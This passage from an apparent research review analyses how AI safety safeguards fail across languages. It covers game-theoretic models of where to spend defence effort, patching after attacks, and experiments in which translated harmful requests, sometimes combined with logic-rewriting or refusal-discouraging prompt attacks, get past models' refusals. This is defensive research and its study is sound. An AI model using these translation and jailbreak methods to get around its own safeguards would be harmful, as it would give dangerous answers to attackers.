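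Secrecy makes more sense for safeguards that, like air marshals, can cover only a few targets at a time. If a company has only a few people who can review suspicious conversations in less common languages, it could choose at random which languages to check each week and keep the schedule secret.

### Protecting speakers instead

A developer that wanted to minimise harm to ordinary speakers would divide the same budget very differently. Suppose that speakers of all four languages are equally likely to make requests that could get a harmful answer. One unit of effort always cuts a rate by 5 points, so it prevents the most harm in the language with the most speakers. The developer should start with English, continue until the rate there is zero, and then move on to Hindi, Swahili and Hmong in that order. (If each further cut cost more than the last, as it probably would, the developer should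 move on sooner.)

With 6.75 units, it would spend 1 on English, 2 on Hindi and the remaining 3.75 on Swahili. Hmong would get nothing, and the attacker's highest gain would be 0.15. Spending 1.25 units on Swahili alone would have done as much to stop the attacker.

This calculation rightly excludes how useful an answer is. A clumsy answer in Hmong may be useless to someone planning a crime but still hurt a Hmong speaker who follows its advice.

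Languages can be weighted by number of speakers, equally, or somewhere in between. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) propose a measure of how well language technology serves the world. It gives a language with *n* speakers a weight proportional to *n*<sup>*τ*</sup>. If *τ* is 1, a language with 100 million speakers counts a hundred times as much as one with 1 million. If *τ* is 0.5, it counts ten times as much, and if *τ* is 0, they count the same.

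The choice of *τ* changes which languages take priority. With *τ* near 1, Blasi and colleagues find that the most valuable improvements are in languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. Values near 0 favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark for tracking progress across languages, reports results for *τ* = 1 and *τ* = 0.

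Whatever the value of *τ*, the measure is still an average, which can hide a weak language. In the example, every unit of effort takes 5 points off one language's rate, so with *τ* at 0 the plain average falls by the same amount whichever language the developer works on. A developer that tracked only this average would have no reason to prefer Swahili to English.

### Fairness to the worst-off language

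Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, argue against relying on averages. They imagine a researcher comparing two models in 15 languages. Model A is better in ten, model B is better in three, and they tie in two. Most researchers would choose the model with the higher average. Choudhury and Deshpande prefer a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, which would favour the model whose lowest score in any language is higher.

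The Rawlsian principle differs from strict equality. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023), for example, defines linguistic fairness as no variation in a model's losses (its prediction errors) across languages. Under a similar standard for safety, a model that gave harmful answers to half of all harmful requests in every language would be perfectly fair. The Rawlsian principle gives no reason to make a model less safe in English, because doing so does not help Hmong speakers.

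If the worst-off language is the one with the highest attack success rate, the developer in the example should start with Hmong. It would take 5 units to bring Hmong down to 25%, level with Swahili, and the other 1.75 units would bring both to about 20.6%. The three aims give these results for the same 6.75 units:

| Aim | English | Hindi | Swahili | Hmong | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
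| Limit the attacker's gain | 5% | 10% | 11.25% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Limit harm to speakers | 0% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Protect the worst-off language | 5% | 10% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.165 |

Against this attacker, the Rawlsian plan does worst of the three plans, and worse than an equal split. It spends most of the budget on a language whose answers are of little use to the attacker and leaves Swahili highly vulnerable.

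Even so, the mathematics of Rawlsian fairness and of security is nearly the same. Choudhury and Deshpande show that the Rawlsian choice is also right for someone who cares only about the weighted average but doesn't know the weights and assumes an adversary will choose them. The adversary would put all the weight on the worst language. A real attacker also focuses on one language, but chooses the one that offers the most gain rather than the one with the highest attack success rate. If answers were equally useful in every language, fairness and security would lead to the same plan, so the two may converge as models get better at writing low-resource languages.

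A developer could easily reduce the attacker's gain in Hmong to zero by making the model refuse every request in Hmong, but Hmong speakers would then lose the use of the model. Any plan designed to stop attackers therefore needs a separate limit on over-refusal.

### Attackers who try every language

The ranking in the table depends on the attacker choosing a single language. An attacker could instead send each request in all four languages and keep the most useful answer. If success in one language is independent of success in another, the attacker's average gain is then 0.28 under the plan designed to limit that gain and 0.19 under the plan for speakers. The speaker plan does better because it eliminates harmful answers in English and Hindi, where they would be most useful to the attacker. But if any request that succeeds in one language also succeeds in every language with a higher success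 rate, the plan designed to limit the attacker's gain does better, with a gain of 0.16 compared with 0.18. A developer would need to know how much failures overlap between languages to choose between the plans.

Research on other security problems also suggests that the rule about leaving low-value targets alone doesn't always hold. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (Xu and Lui, 2022) models an attacker who can hit many targets at once, such as the customers of several banks. In one version of the model, both sides spend only on the more valuable targets. In another, the chance of a breach depends on the attacker's share of the two sides' combined force, and both sides spend something on every target. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) models attackers who don't always choose the best target, which gives the defender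 some reason to protect the others.

### Combining the aims

Developers face both attackers and accidents. Powell's paper on limited resources considers a similar mixture in public health, where the same spending may help against both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. A developer could address both risks by setting a ceiling on the attacker's gain, spending enough to bring every language below it, and dividing the rest of the budget according to the number of speakers.

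In the example, a ceiling of 0.12 would take 4 units, split equally between Swahili and Hmong. The other 2.75 units would bring the attack success rate to zero in English and to 1.25% in Hindi. The rates in Swahili and Hmong would still be 15% and 40%, so this compromise does little for Hmong speakers. A developer that also wanted to protect them could add a ceiling on the attack success rate itself.

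The right ceiling also depends on the type of request. For help with biological weapons, one determined attacker may matter more than millions of ordinary users, so a developer has reason to set a very low ceiling on the gain. For advice about self-harm, the people at risk are mostly the users, so it makes more sense to focus on how many there are and how badly the model fails them.

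## Theory: uncertainty, patching after attacks, and attackers who look elsewhere

To lower the attacker's highest gain, a developer has to know the gain in every language. A developer that has tested twenty languages has to guess the gain in the rest. It could test more languages before release. It could also release the model, see which languages attackers use, and strengthen the safeguards in those languages, much as software companies patch security holes after someone exploits them.

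### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, study a defender who starts with guesses and learns from attacks. The defender owns an asset that faces *n* threats, and can buy a separate defence against each. Every round has three steps:

1. The defender chooses which threats to block, with only a rough idea of what each would cost an attacker to carry out.
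2. The attacker, who knows the true costs, finds the cheapest threat that is still open and uses it if the attack would be profitable.
3. The defender sees which threat the attacker used and can block it from then on.

In their example, 25 threats face an asset that is worth $1 million and earns $50,000 a round. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on up to $39,000. The true costs vary randomly around these estimates. At an uncertainty of 0 the estimates are exact, and at 4 they are typically wrong by a few thousand dollars, so an attack that looks expensive may turn out to be the cheapest.

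Böhme and Moore compare a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack:

| Uncertainty | One decision: defences | One decision: rounds with an attack | Patching: defences at the start | Patching: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

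When the guesses are exact, eleven defences are best. They block every attack that costs $25,000 or less, and no attacker would pay more than that if attackers gain what the defender loses. The reported 51.5% return on security spending implies that the defences cost about $16,500 a round.

At an uncertainty of 4, a defender who must decide once does best to buy nothing and suffer an attack every round. Even with eleven defences, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of the other fourteen attacks costs less than $25,000 to carry out. The defender would be paying $16,500 a round to avoid a $25,000 loss about one time in five. More defences would lower the risk, but never by enough to cover their cost.

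Patching still works for this defender because each attack shows where the next defence should go. It can also save money when the defender's guesses are fairly good. At an uncertainty of 1, the patching defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the defender who decides once. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are side effects of a sensible strategy, not engineering failures.

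They illustrate the process with payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals moved to cash machines abroad and to purchases made without presenting a card, where losses rose well above the banks' forecasts. Many banks then began issuing readers that check PINs for online payments.

### From threats to languages

For languages, the cost of an attack is the time and number of attempts needed to get a usable harmful answer. A developer can guess this from the amount of text in a language or from results in related languages, but may be badly wrong. For example, Zhang and colleagues found many model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. With 25 languages and an uncertainty of 4, the developer would begin by defending the seven that looked weakest, then defend others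 as attackers found them.

In the example, attackers soon run out of profitable options, but real models have many more than 25 languages to protect, and the costs of attacking them may not rise so steadily. If a model had 200 languages that were all worth attacking, and each breach led to a patch in one language, the developer would suffer 200 breaches before attackers ran out, or fewer if the patches transferred to related languages. The example also leaves out red-teaming, which a developer can use to find weak languages without waiting for an attack.

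The best number of languages to protect at the start also depends on how much of the cost is upfront. Much of the work in a new language comes before the first improvement, because the developer has to find and train annotators and write guidelines. Böhme and Moore find that, at moderate levels of uncertainty, such upfront costs lead a defender who patches after attacks to protect more from the beginning.

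A developer could also overreact to the latest attack, for example by moving all its annotators to Zulu after a breach in Zulu, and then all of them to Hmong after a breach in Hmong. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that a defender who only reacts can stay within a limited factor of the best fixed plan made in advance, if the defender learns from the whole history of attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. This holds even when the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy and doesn't have to act rationally.

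### When waiting costs too much

Patching works well in Böhme and Moore's example partly because the losses are small. An attack costs half of what the asset earns in a round, so even a defender who suffers one every round still makes money. A company might view the use of its chatbot for petty fraud this way. It can't view help with a biological weapon this way, because a patch does nothing about an answer that someone already has. Böhme and Moore point out that they count only the defender's own losses. If the public bears most of the harm, a company may find it profitable to wait when society would want it to act.

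The defender in the example also notices every attack, whereas people who get harmful answers from a chatbot have no reason to tell the company. If the company notices a share *q* of the breaches in a language, it will patch that language after an average of 1/*q* breaches. That means two breaches if it notices half of them, and a hundred if it notices 1%.

A simple calculation combines these conditions. Let *c* be the cost of protecting a language, *p* the chance that attackers will ever use it, and *L* the loss from each breach. Protecting the language now costs *c*. Waiting costs *p* × (*L*/*q* + *c*) on average, because if attackers come, the developer suffers 1/*q* breaches and then pays for the protection anyway. Suppose that protection costs $20,000 and the chance of attack is 10%. With invented losses, the comparison looks like this:

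| Type of harm | Loss per breach | Share noticed | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, well-monitored language | $2,000 | 50% | $2,400 |
| Fraud, poorly monitored language | $2,000 | 1% | $22,000 |
| Help with a weapon | $10 million | 100% | About $1 million |

Waiting makes sense only in the first case. Each breach does no more damage in the poorly monitored language than in the well-monitored one, but the breaches go on for much longer. When a breach gives someone help with a weapon, waiting is a mistake even if the company notices every breach.

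Patching also requires control over the model. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the old one.

### Which failures developers hear about

Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that developers may notice the fewest breaches in the languages with the weakest safeguards. Automated red-teaming programs now find more vulnerabilities than human testers on standard benchmarks, at lower cost. But they search for harms on a list that developers wrote, usually in English and with Western laws and institutions in mind. Gaikwad argues that even a thorough search rarely finds a harm that the list leaves out.

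Developers can try to fill the gap after release by extending the list and retraining the model when incidents occur. Gaikwad accepts that this patching does some good. But developers can learn only from incidents they hear about, which depends on who reports them, in what language and through which institution. If nobody reports failures in Yoruba, faster patching will mainly improve safety in the languages that people already report on.

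Gaikwad compares this to the history of pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. Researchers documented the effect of skin colour in 2005, but this did not prompt a fix. In 2020, after doctors had used oximeters for decades, another team reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

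Studies of public incident databases support the claim about reporting. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on that database and two others and notes that all three rely mainly on English-language sources. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), such databases also over-represent large English-speaking AI companies.

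*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes an incident's route into a database as a series of filters. For instance, someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, and the record has to reach a person who will report it. The biases at each stage multiply. If an incident in English has an 80% chance of passing each of four stages, it has a 41% chance of passing them all. An incident in another language with half that chance at each stage would have a 2.6% chance.

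This evidence concerns public databases, and developers have other sources. A company that runs its own model can search its records of conversations, read complaints, and pay outsiders to report weaknesses, so it may know more about failures in Yoruba than the public record suggests. But nobody can read millions of conversations, so the company needs filters to find the harmful ones, and Azime and colleagues found that some filters tend to miss harm in African languages. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if reporting systems detected harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English. A company could check this by comparing how long it takes to discover and fix failures in each language.

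Gaikwad also ran a small test on Llama 3.1 8B, using requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. A program translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and a small version of the filter Llama Guard judged the answers. Gaikwad ran 100 requests in each language, then excluded the 25 about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.

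None of the remaining 75 requests got an unsafe answer in English. In the other five languages, they got 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts (9.3%), ranging from 5 in Tagalog to 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. The 25 requests that included a passage of background text made up a third of the prompts but accounted for 24 of the 35 unsafe answers.

Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.13% of the time. This overstates the certainty somewhat, because the same 75 requests appear in all five languages, so the 375 results are not independent. The difference remains when each language is compared with English separately. If English and Tagalog were equally safe, the chance that all five unsafe answers would be in Tagalog is 1 in 32. For Swahili and Bengali, which had eight unsafe answers each, the chance is 1 in 256.

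The judge is a bigger concern, because no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers and Gaikwad did not measure the filter's errors. The test also doesn't measure patching directly, since it tracks how often the model fails and not how quickly anyone would find out. The rates are far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues reported for GPT-4. Gaikwad suggests this is because developers have learned from past incidents, but the two studies tested different companies' models with different requests, so the difference may have other causes.

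### Why most weak points go unattacked

The harm from waiting also depends on *p*, the chance that attackers will use a weak language at all. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) argues that most attacks on the internet don't follow weakest-link reasoning, which suggests that attackers will find any weak point sooner or later.

They start by asking why so few people were hacked when most of the roughly two billion internet users at the time ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5%. If attackers always exploited the weakest link, nearly everyone would have been a victim. But there are far too few attackers to study each user and find the best way in.

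Most attackers instead try the same method on huge numbers of people, and the method has to pay on average. In Florêncio and Herley's model, an attacker's expected profit is:

(1 − *f*) × (the sum of *v*(*i*) × *G*(*i*) over everyone attacked) − *C*

Here *v*(*i*) is the chance that the attack works on person *i*, *G*(*i*) is what the attacker would gain from that person, *f* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud, and *C* is the cost of the whole campaign. Careful users lower the sum. If enough people are careful, the attack loses money and nobody runs it, so careless users are protected too. Against mass attacks, security therefore works more like Varian's total-effort rule than the weakest-link rule.

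Their best example is the habit of using a dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of people do this at their bank, 1% have a dog whose name a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. One account in a million is then open to attack. If that account contains $100 and a hundred attackers try this, each can expect to make $1 from researching a million people.

An attack can also go unused because an easier one exists. Researchers found a way to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN, but European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* adds that attackers often can't tell who is worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible trait about 500 times as common among profitable targets as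 among others.

Attackers do seem to be selective. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (2015), Allodi and Massacci analysed attacks on more than a million computers that ran Symantec's security software. For any version of a program, a single vulnerability accounted for the great majority of attacks, and attackers typically took about two years to replace it. They adopted new methods when users updated their software and the old method stopped working, not when someone discovered another vulnerability.

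### Which attackers of AI models this fits

The argument fits bulk fraud fairly well. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a million messages, one recipient in 50,000 pays $200, and banks reverse half of the payments. The campaign brings in $2,000. If it costs $1,500 to run, the profit is $500. Safeguards that often fail would still make the fraud unprofitable if they added $600 to the cost through closed accounts, failed attempts and clumsy translations that need correcting. The fraudster may also not need a translation attack if some trick in English is easier, though what attackers choose in practice is a separate question.

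Fraud against speakers of a small language is also limited because there are few people to target. At the same response rate, a campaign that reached 50,000 Hmong speakers would find one victim and bring in $100. The low return would protect them even if the model's safeguards in Hmong were poor.

But this protection depends on the cost of tailoring an attack, which language models reduce. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers will be able to adapt attacks to individual victims and search for easy bugs in thousands of products with only a few thousand users each. They found that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected the incentives to grow as models became cheaper. The same change could make fraud in small languages profitable.

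The argument doesn't apply to someone who wants a single dangerous answer, such as a missing step in making a weapon. Florêncio and Herley consider only attackers motivated by money, and they accept that an attacker with one particular target does look for its weakest link. A mass attacker's successes have to cover the cost of every failure, whereas someone who is refused in nineteen languages and gets an answer in the twentieth has lost perhaps an hour.

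An AI model also differs from a population of internet users in ways that help even the mass attacker. Users have different weaknesses, so an attacker has to find out who has which, but anyone who uses a model can exploit a weakness in its Hausa. Attackers who find the same bank account must share the money in it, while a model can give the same harmful answer to any number of people.

A lack of attacks in some language does not show that its safeguards work. Allodi and Massacci's findings suggest that mass attackers may keep using a method they already have until a patch stops it, and will then look for another. Dedicated attackers, who pursue one target, are hard to study because they produce so few attacks, so a developer that relied on past incidents would learn mostly about mass attackers such as fraudsters.

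For fraud in a poorly monitored language, the chance of attack might be 1% instead of the 10% in the earlier calculation. The average cost of waiting would then fall from $22,000 to $2,200, so waiting would be better for the developer than spending $20,000 on protection. For help with a weapon, waiting would still cost about $100,000 on average. But protecting one language wouldn't be enough, because a determined person who is refused in Hmong can try Lao. For such requests, safeguards have to work before release in every language the model writes well enough to be useful.

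## Experiments that translate harmful requests

To test how well a model's safeguards work in a language, researchers usually translate a set of harmful English requests into that language, send them to the model and grade the answers. Since 2023 they have done this with dozens of models and in as many as 79 languages, and their results conflict. Some models give harmful answers far more often in low-resource languages, while others give them most often in English.

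### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues used 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. They translated each request into twelve languages with Google Translate and translated GPT-4's answers back into English the same way. People then sorted the answers into harmful, refused and unclear (nonsensical or off-topic). In English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests.

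The study's best-known figure, 79%, is not the rate for any one language. It counts a request as answered if it got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages:

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| At least one of the four | 79.0% | | |

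This is the right measure for an attacker who looks for the weakest link. But it isn't comparable with rates for single languages, such as those in Gaikwad's small test. Even the worst single language here had a much lower rate.

The failures also overlapped little between languages, so an attacker gained a good deal by switching. If the same requests had got through every time, adding three languages to Zulu would have gained the attacker nothing. The actual combined success rate was close to the 84% expected if success in each language had been independent of the others.

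GPT-4 refused less than 5% of the requests in Hmong. Two-thirds of its Hmong answers were unclear because it repeated itself, misread the request or only translated it into English. Of the clear answers, 86% in Hmong and 76% in Zulu were harmful. The safeguards may therefore have been weakest in Hmong, where GPT-4's poor command of the language may have prevented more harmful answers.

Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 but had native speakers translate their benchmark, MultiJail. The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. The English rate was just under 1% in both, and the Bengali rate was 13.3% with Yong and colleagues' machine translations and 12.7% with the human translations. The combined rate for MultiJail's nine non-English languages was only 27.3%, probably in part because MultiJail doesn't include Zulu or Scots Gaelic. On average, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers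 to 3.6% of requests in high-resource languages, 4.1% in medium-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource languages.

That pattern weakened when Deng and colleagues added a popular English jailbreak prompt to each request. The rate rose to 28% in English and to an average of 41% in the other languages. An attacker who could try all three languages in a group succeeded with 60% of requests in the high-resource and medium-resource groups and 69% in the low-resource group. With all nine languages, the attacker succeeded with 79% of requests, which matches the AdvBench figure only by coincidence.

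### Requests that a model refuses in English

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in 78 low-resource languages. The study counted only requests that got a safe answer in English, because an attacker doesn't need to translate a request that the model already answers. It measured the share of these requests that got an unsafe answer after translation, which Migone calls the bypass rate. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

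High rates were concentrated in certain language families, mostly the same ones for every model. Migone could not separate this shared pattern from the effect of defective translations, so some families may stand out because the translated requests were garbled. But the models also differed in which families were weakest, and those differences remained after every control, so a developer can't safely rely on a list of weak languages from tests of another developer's model.

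The study also does not show which model is safest. Migone calculated the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes that should all estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes, although the answers were identical.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data sells multilingual training data and related services, so it stands to gain if developers worry about their safeguards in other languages. In November 2025 the company released a study with nearly the same title and the same number of models and languages as Migone's, but named another employee, David Harper, as lead author (Welo Data, 2025). The two studies may well draw on the same data.

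Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the earlier study's method. The company took prompts from five public datasets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, translated them with commercial software, and had people check a sample. A program graded the 210,000 answers, or about 266 prompts per language for each model. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, two families spoken in Africa, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate in the Indo-European group were 30%, the rate in the African families would be 41 to 45%. The company attributed the difference to a shortage of data, but Migone is more cautious about the cause in his paper.

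A bypass rate also needs careful reading. Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful requests, first in English and then in Tesh, the invented language from the first example:

| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in English | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful answers in Tesh | 30 | 35 |
| Requests answered in both languages | 8 | 25 |
| Bypass rate | 22 of 90 (24%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Requests answered in at least one language | 32 | 50 |

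Model S is safer in Tesh than in English, but its bypass rate is still 17% because it answers some requests in Tesh that it refuses in English. The bypass rate can't fall below zero, so it can't show that English is the weaker language. It also makes R look worse than S, although an attacker who can use both languages can get far more harmful answers from S. The measure suits a developer who wants to know what translation adds to an attack, but total risk also depends on how often harmful requests succeed in English.

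Chance can also raise a bypass rate. Models often answer the same request differently on different tries, so some requests that a model refuses in English would get through on a second try in English.

### When English is the weakest language

Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail requests to 16 models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Most were the smaller, cheaper models in their family. They ran each model at up to four settings that control how varied its answers are, which gave 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to every request in every language, 1.9 million in all. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with two human graders 93% and 97% of the time.

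Attack success rates were highest in English for 22 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the 2023 studies would suggest. Configurations of the same model are not independent evidence, but counting only one per model, English was still the worst language for 6 of the 16 models.

Grok accounts for most of the effect. Its models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. DeepSeek's rate across all ten languages was about 3%, so its reversal is less useful to an attacker.

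To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the AI model takes the place of the student, and a safe answer counts as correct. For model *j*, request *i* and language *l*, the chance of a safe answer is:

*P*(safe) = σ( *α*(*i*) × [*θ*(*j*) + *δ*(*j*, *l*) − *β*(*i*) − *γ*(*l*) − *τ*(*i*, *l*)] )

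The terms are:

- *θ*(*j*): how safe the model is in general
- *δ*(*j*, *l*): how much safer this model is in language *l* than in English, with a negative value if it is less safe
- *β*(*i*): how difficult the request is to handle safely in English
- *γ*(*l*): how much difficulty the language adds for every model and request
- *τ*(*i*, *l*): how much difficulty this particular request gains in this language (unrelated to the *τ* in Blasi and colleagues' measure)
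- *α*(*i*): how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns the result into a probability. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero, so for a model with a *θ* of 1 and a request with a *β* of 0 and an *α* of 2, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. In a language where *δ* is −0.2 and *γ* is 0.3, it falls to σ(1), or 73%. If the request also has a *τ* of 1 in that language, the chance drops to σ(−1), or 27%.

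An ordinary attack success rate mixes all these effects. Separating them requires some assumptions, because a difficult language looks much like a language in which many individual requests happen to be difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that behaved similarly in every language as reference points, and assumed that most values of *τ* are close to zero.

By this analysis, Grok's reversal comes from weak safeguards in general. Its non-reasoning configurations are unusually unsafe in English rather than unusually safe in Bengali. Their average *θ* was −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations, and they were only slightly safer outside English.

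Language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in *τ*, and the rest was specific to individual requests. The points a developer has to defend in the weakest-link game are therefore closer to combinations of request and language than to whole languages. For example, a model with good average safeguards in Thai may still fail on one kind of theft. This finding fits the GPT-4 results, in which different requests got through in different languages.

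### Checks on the English reversal

Obvious failures to understand the language do not explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese than in English. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for such failures, and it found them in about 2% of Grok's answers across the three languages and in 4% of those in Javanese. Excluding these answers moved every rate by less than one percentage point, and English remained at least 6 points less safe than any of the three. The check would probably miss subtler failures, such as a fluent answer to a slightly different question.

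The test set had more translation errors than one would expect from native speakers. Deng and colleagues had aimed for at least 97% of translations to pass their quality check. Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. These raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and 66 with noticeable problems, or 11% in total. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and one about selling drugs to children became a question about medicine. Such errors can make a model look less safe than it is, since it may answer a seemingly innocent question when the grader expects a refusal. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, so errors account for some extreme cases and not for the general pattern.

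The original requests may also work best in English, because most of them come from conversations in which people tried to make an English-speaking model misbehave. Zhang and colleagues reply that this would affect every family of models, whereas the reversal is concentrated in a few. They also repeated the experiment with XSafety, a test set that relies on machine translation and has six languages that MultiJail lacks. English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

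### Translation combined with other attacks

An attacker can also translate a request and disguise it. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. They sent each request plainly and then with two kinds of attack. The logic attack rewrites the request as a formal logical expression. The prompt attack surrounds it with instructions that discourage refusal and text tuned to make the model agree. These are their rates for the 200 HarmBench requests, in English and in whichever of the ten languages was worst:

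| Model | Plain: English | Plain: worst | Logic: English | Logic: worst | Prompt: English | Prompt: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% (Bengali) | 61% | 65% (Arabic) | 15% | 82% (Bengali) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 6% (English, Swahili) | 6% | 29.5% (Swahili) | 0% | 47.5% (Swahili) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 47.5% (Telugu) | 80% | 80% (English) | 99% | 99% (English) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% | 39.5% (Swahili) | 59.5% | 63% (Arabic) | 99.5% | 99.5% (English) |
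| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 54% (Bengali) | 74% | 74% (English) | 94.5% | 98% (German) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 49.5% (Telugu) | 66.5% | 66.5% (English) | 47.5% | 92% (Turkish) |

Seven of the ten languages were each the least safe in at least one of the eighteen combinations. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under the logic attack. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow unusual instructions better in languages they are more proficient in, which would make some attacks more effective in those languages.

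That explanation fits the four Qwen and Llama models better than it fits GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt attack did the most damage to GPT-4o in Bengali and to Claude Sonnet 4 in Swahili, while both models resisted it fairly well in English. One possible reason is that their developers had trained them against such prompts mainly in English.

The results also depended on which benchmark the requests came from. In Bengali, Qwen2.5 14B gave unsafe answers to 15.5% of the plain HarmBench requests but only 1.5% of the AdvBench ones.

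Atil and colleagues then tried two defences. The first prompts the model to check its own answer for harm. For GPT-4o under the prompt attack, this cut the average rate over the ten languages from 28% to 4%. The Bengali rate fell from 82% to 25%, and the rate in every other language was 4% or lower. With Llama 3.1 70B, the same defence raised the English rate under the prompt attack from 47.5% to about 85%.

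The second defence was a small filter trained only on one model's answers to plain requests. The best versions recognised harmful answers to the two attacks fairly well, with F1 scores of 87 to 89%. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best F1 score was 68%, and nearly half of the flagged answers were harmless.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things and tested different languages. Migone's positive bypass rates do not contradict the English reversal, because a model can show both, as S does in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues tested ten languages, of which only three are low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). They did not test Zulu or Hmong, and Grok being safer in Bengali than in English is only weak evidence of how safe it would be in those languages.

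A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's poor ability in a language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a model that refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa. A judge model rated 96% of those refusals as low quality, and the tested model was unhelpful on 74% of harmless Hausa requests. The paper concludes that the model's apparent safety came largely from its poor Hausa. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) similarly found that small models that officially support only high-resource languages had higher attack success rates in those languages, and it warns against taking their low rates in Swahili as evidence of safety.

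How researchers grade the answers can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applied three graders to attacks in low-resource languages on three models. Keyword matching gave success rates of 92 to 100%, a trained classifier gave 50 to 80%, and a model judge using the criteria of a test called StrongREJECT gave 0 to 6%. Without independent labels for the individual answers, the comparison can't show which grader was right. But *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distrust the highest figures. It found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, and that earlier graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. A study that counts any answer other than a refusal as harmful will therefore rate some languages as weak even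 though the answers would be of little use to an attacker.

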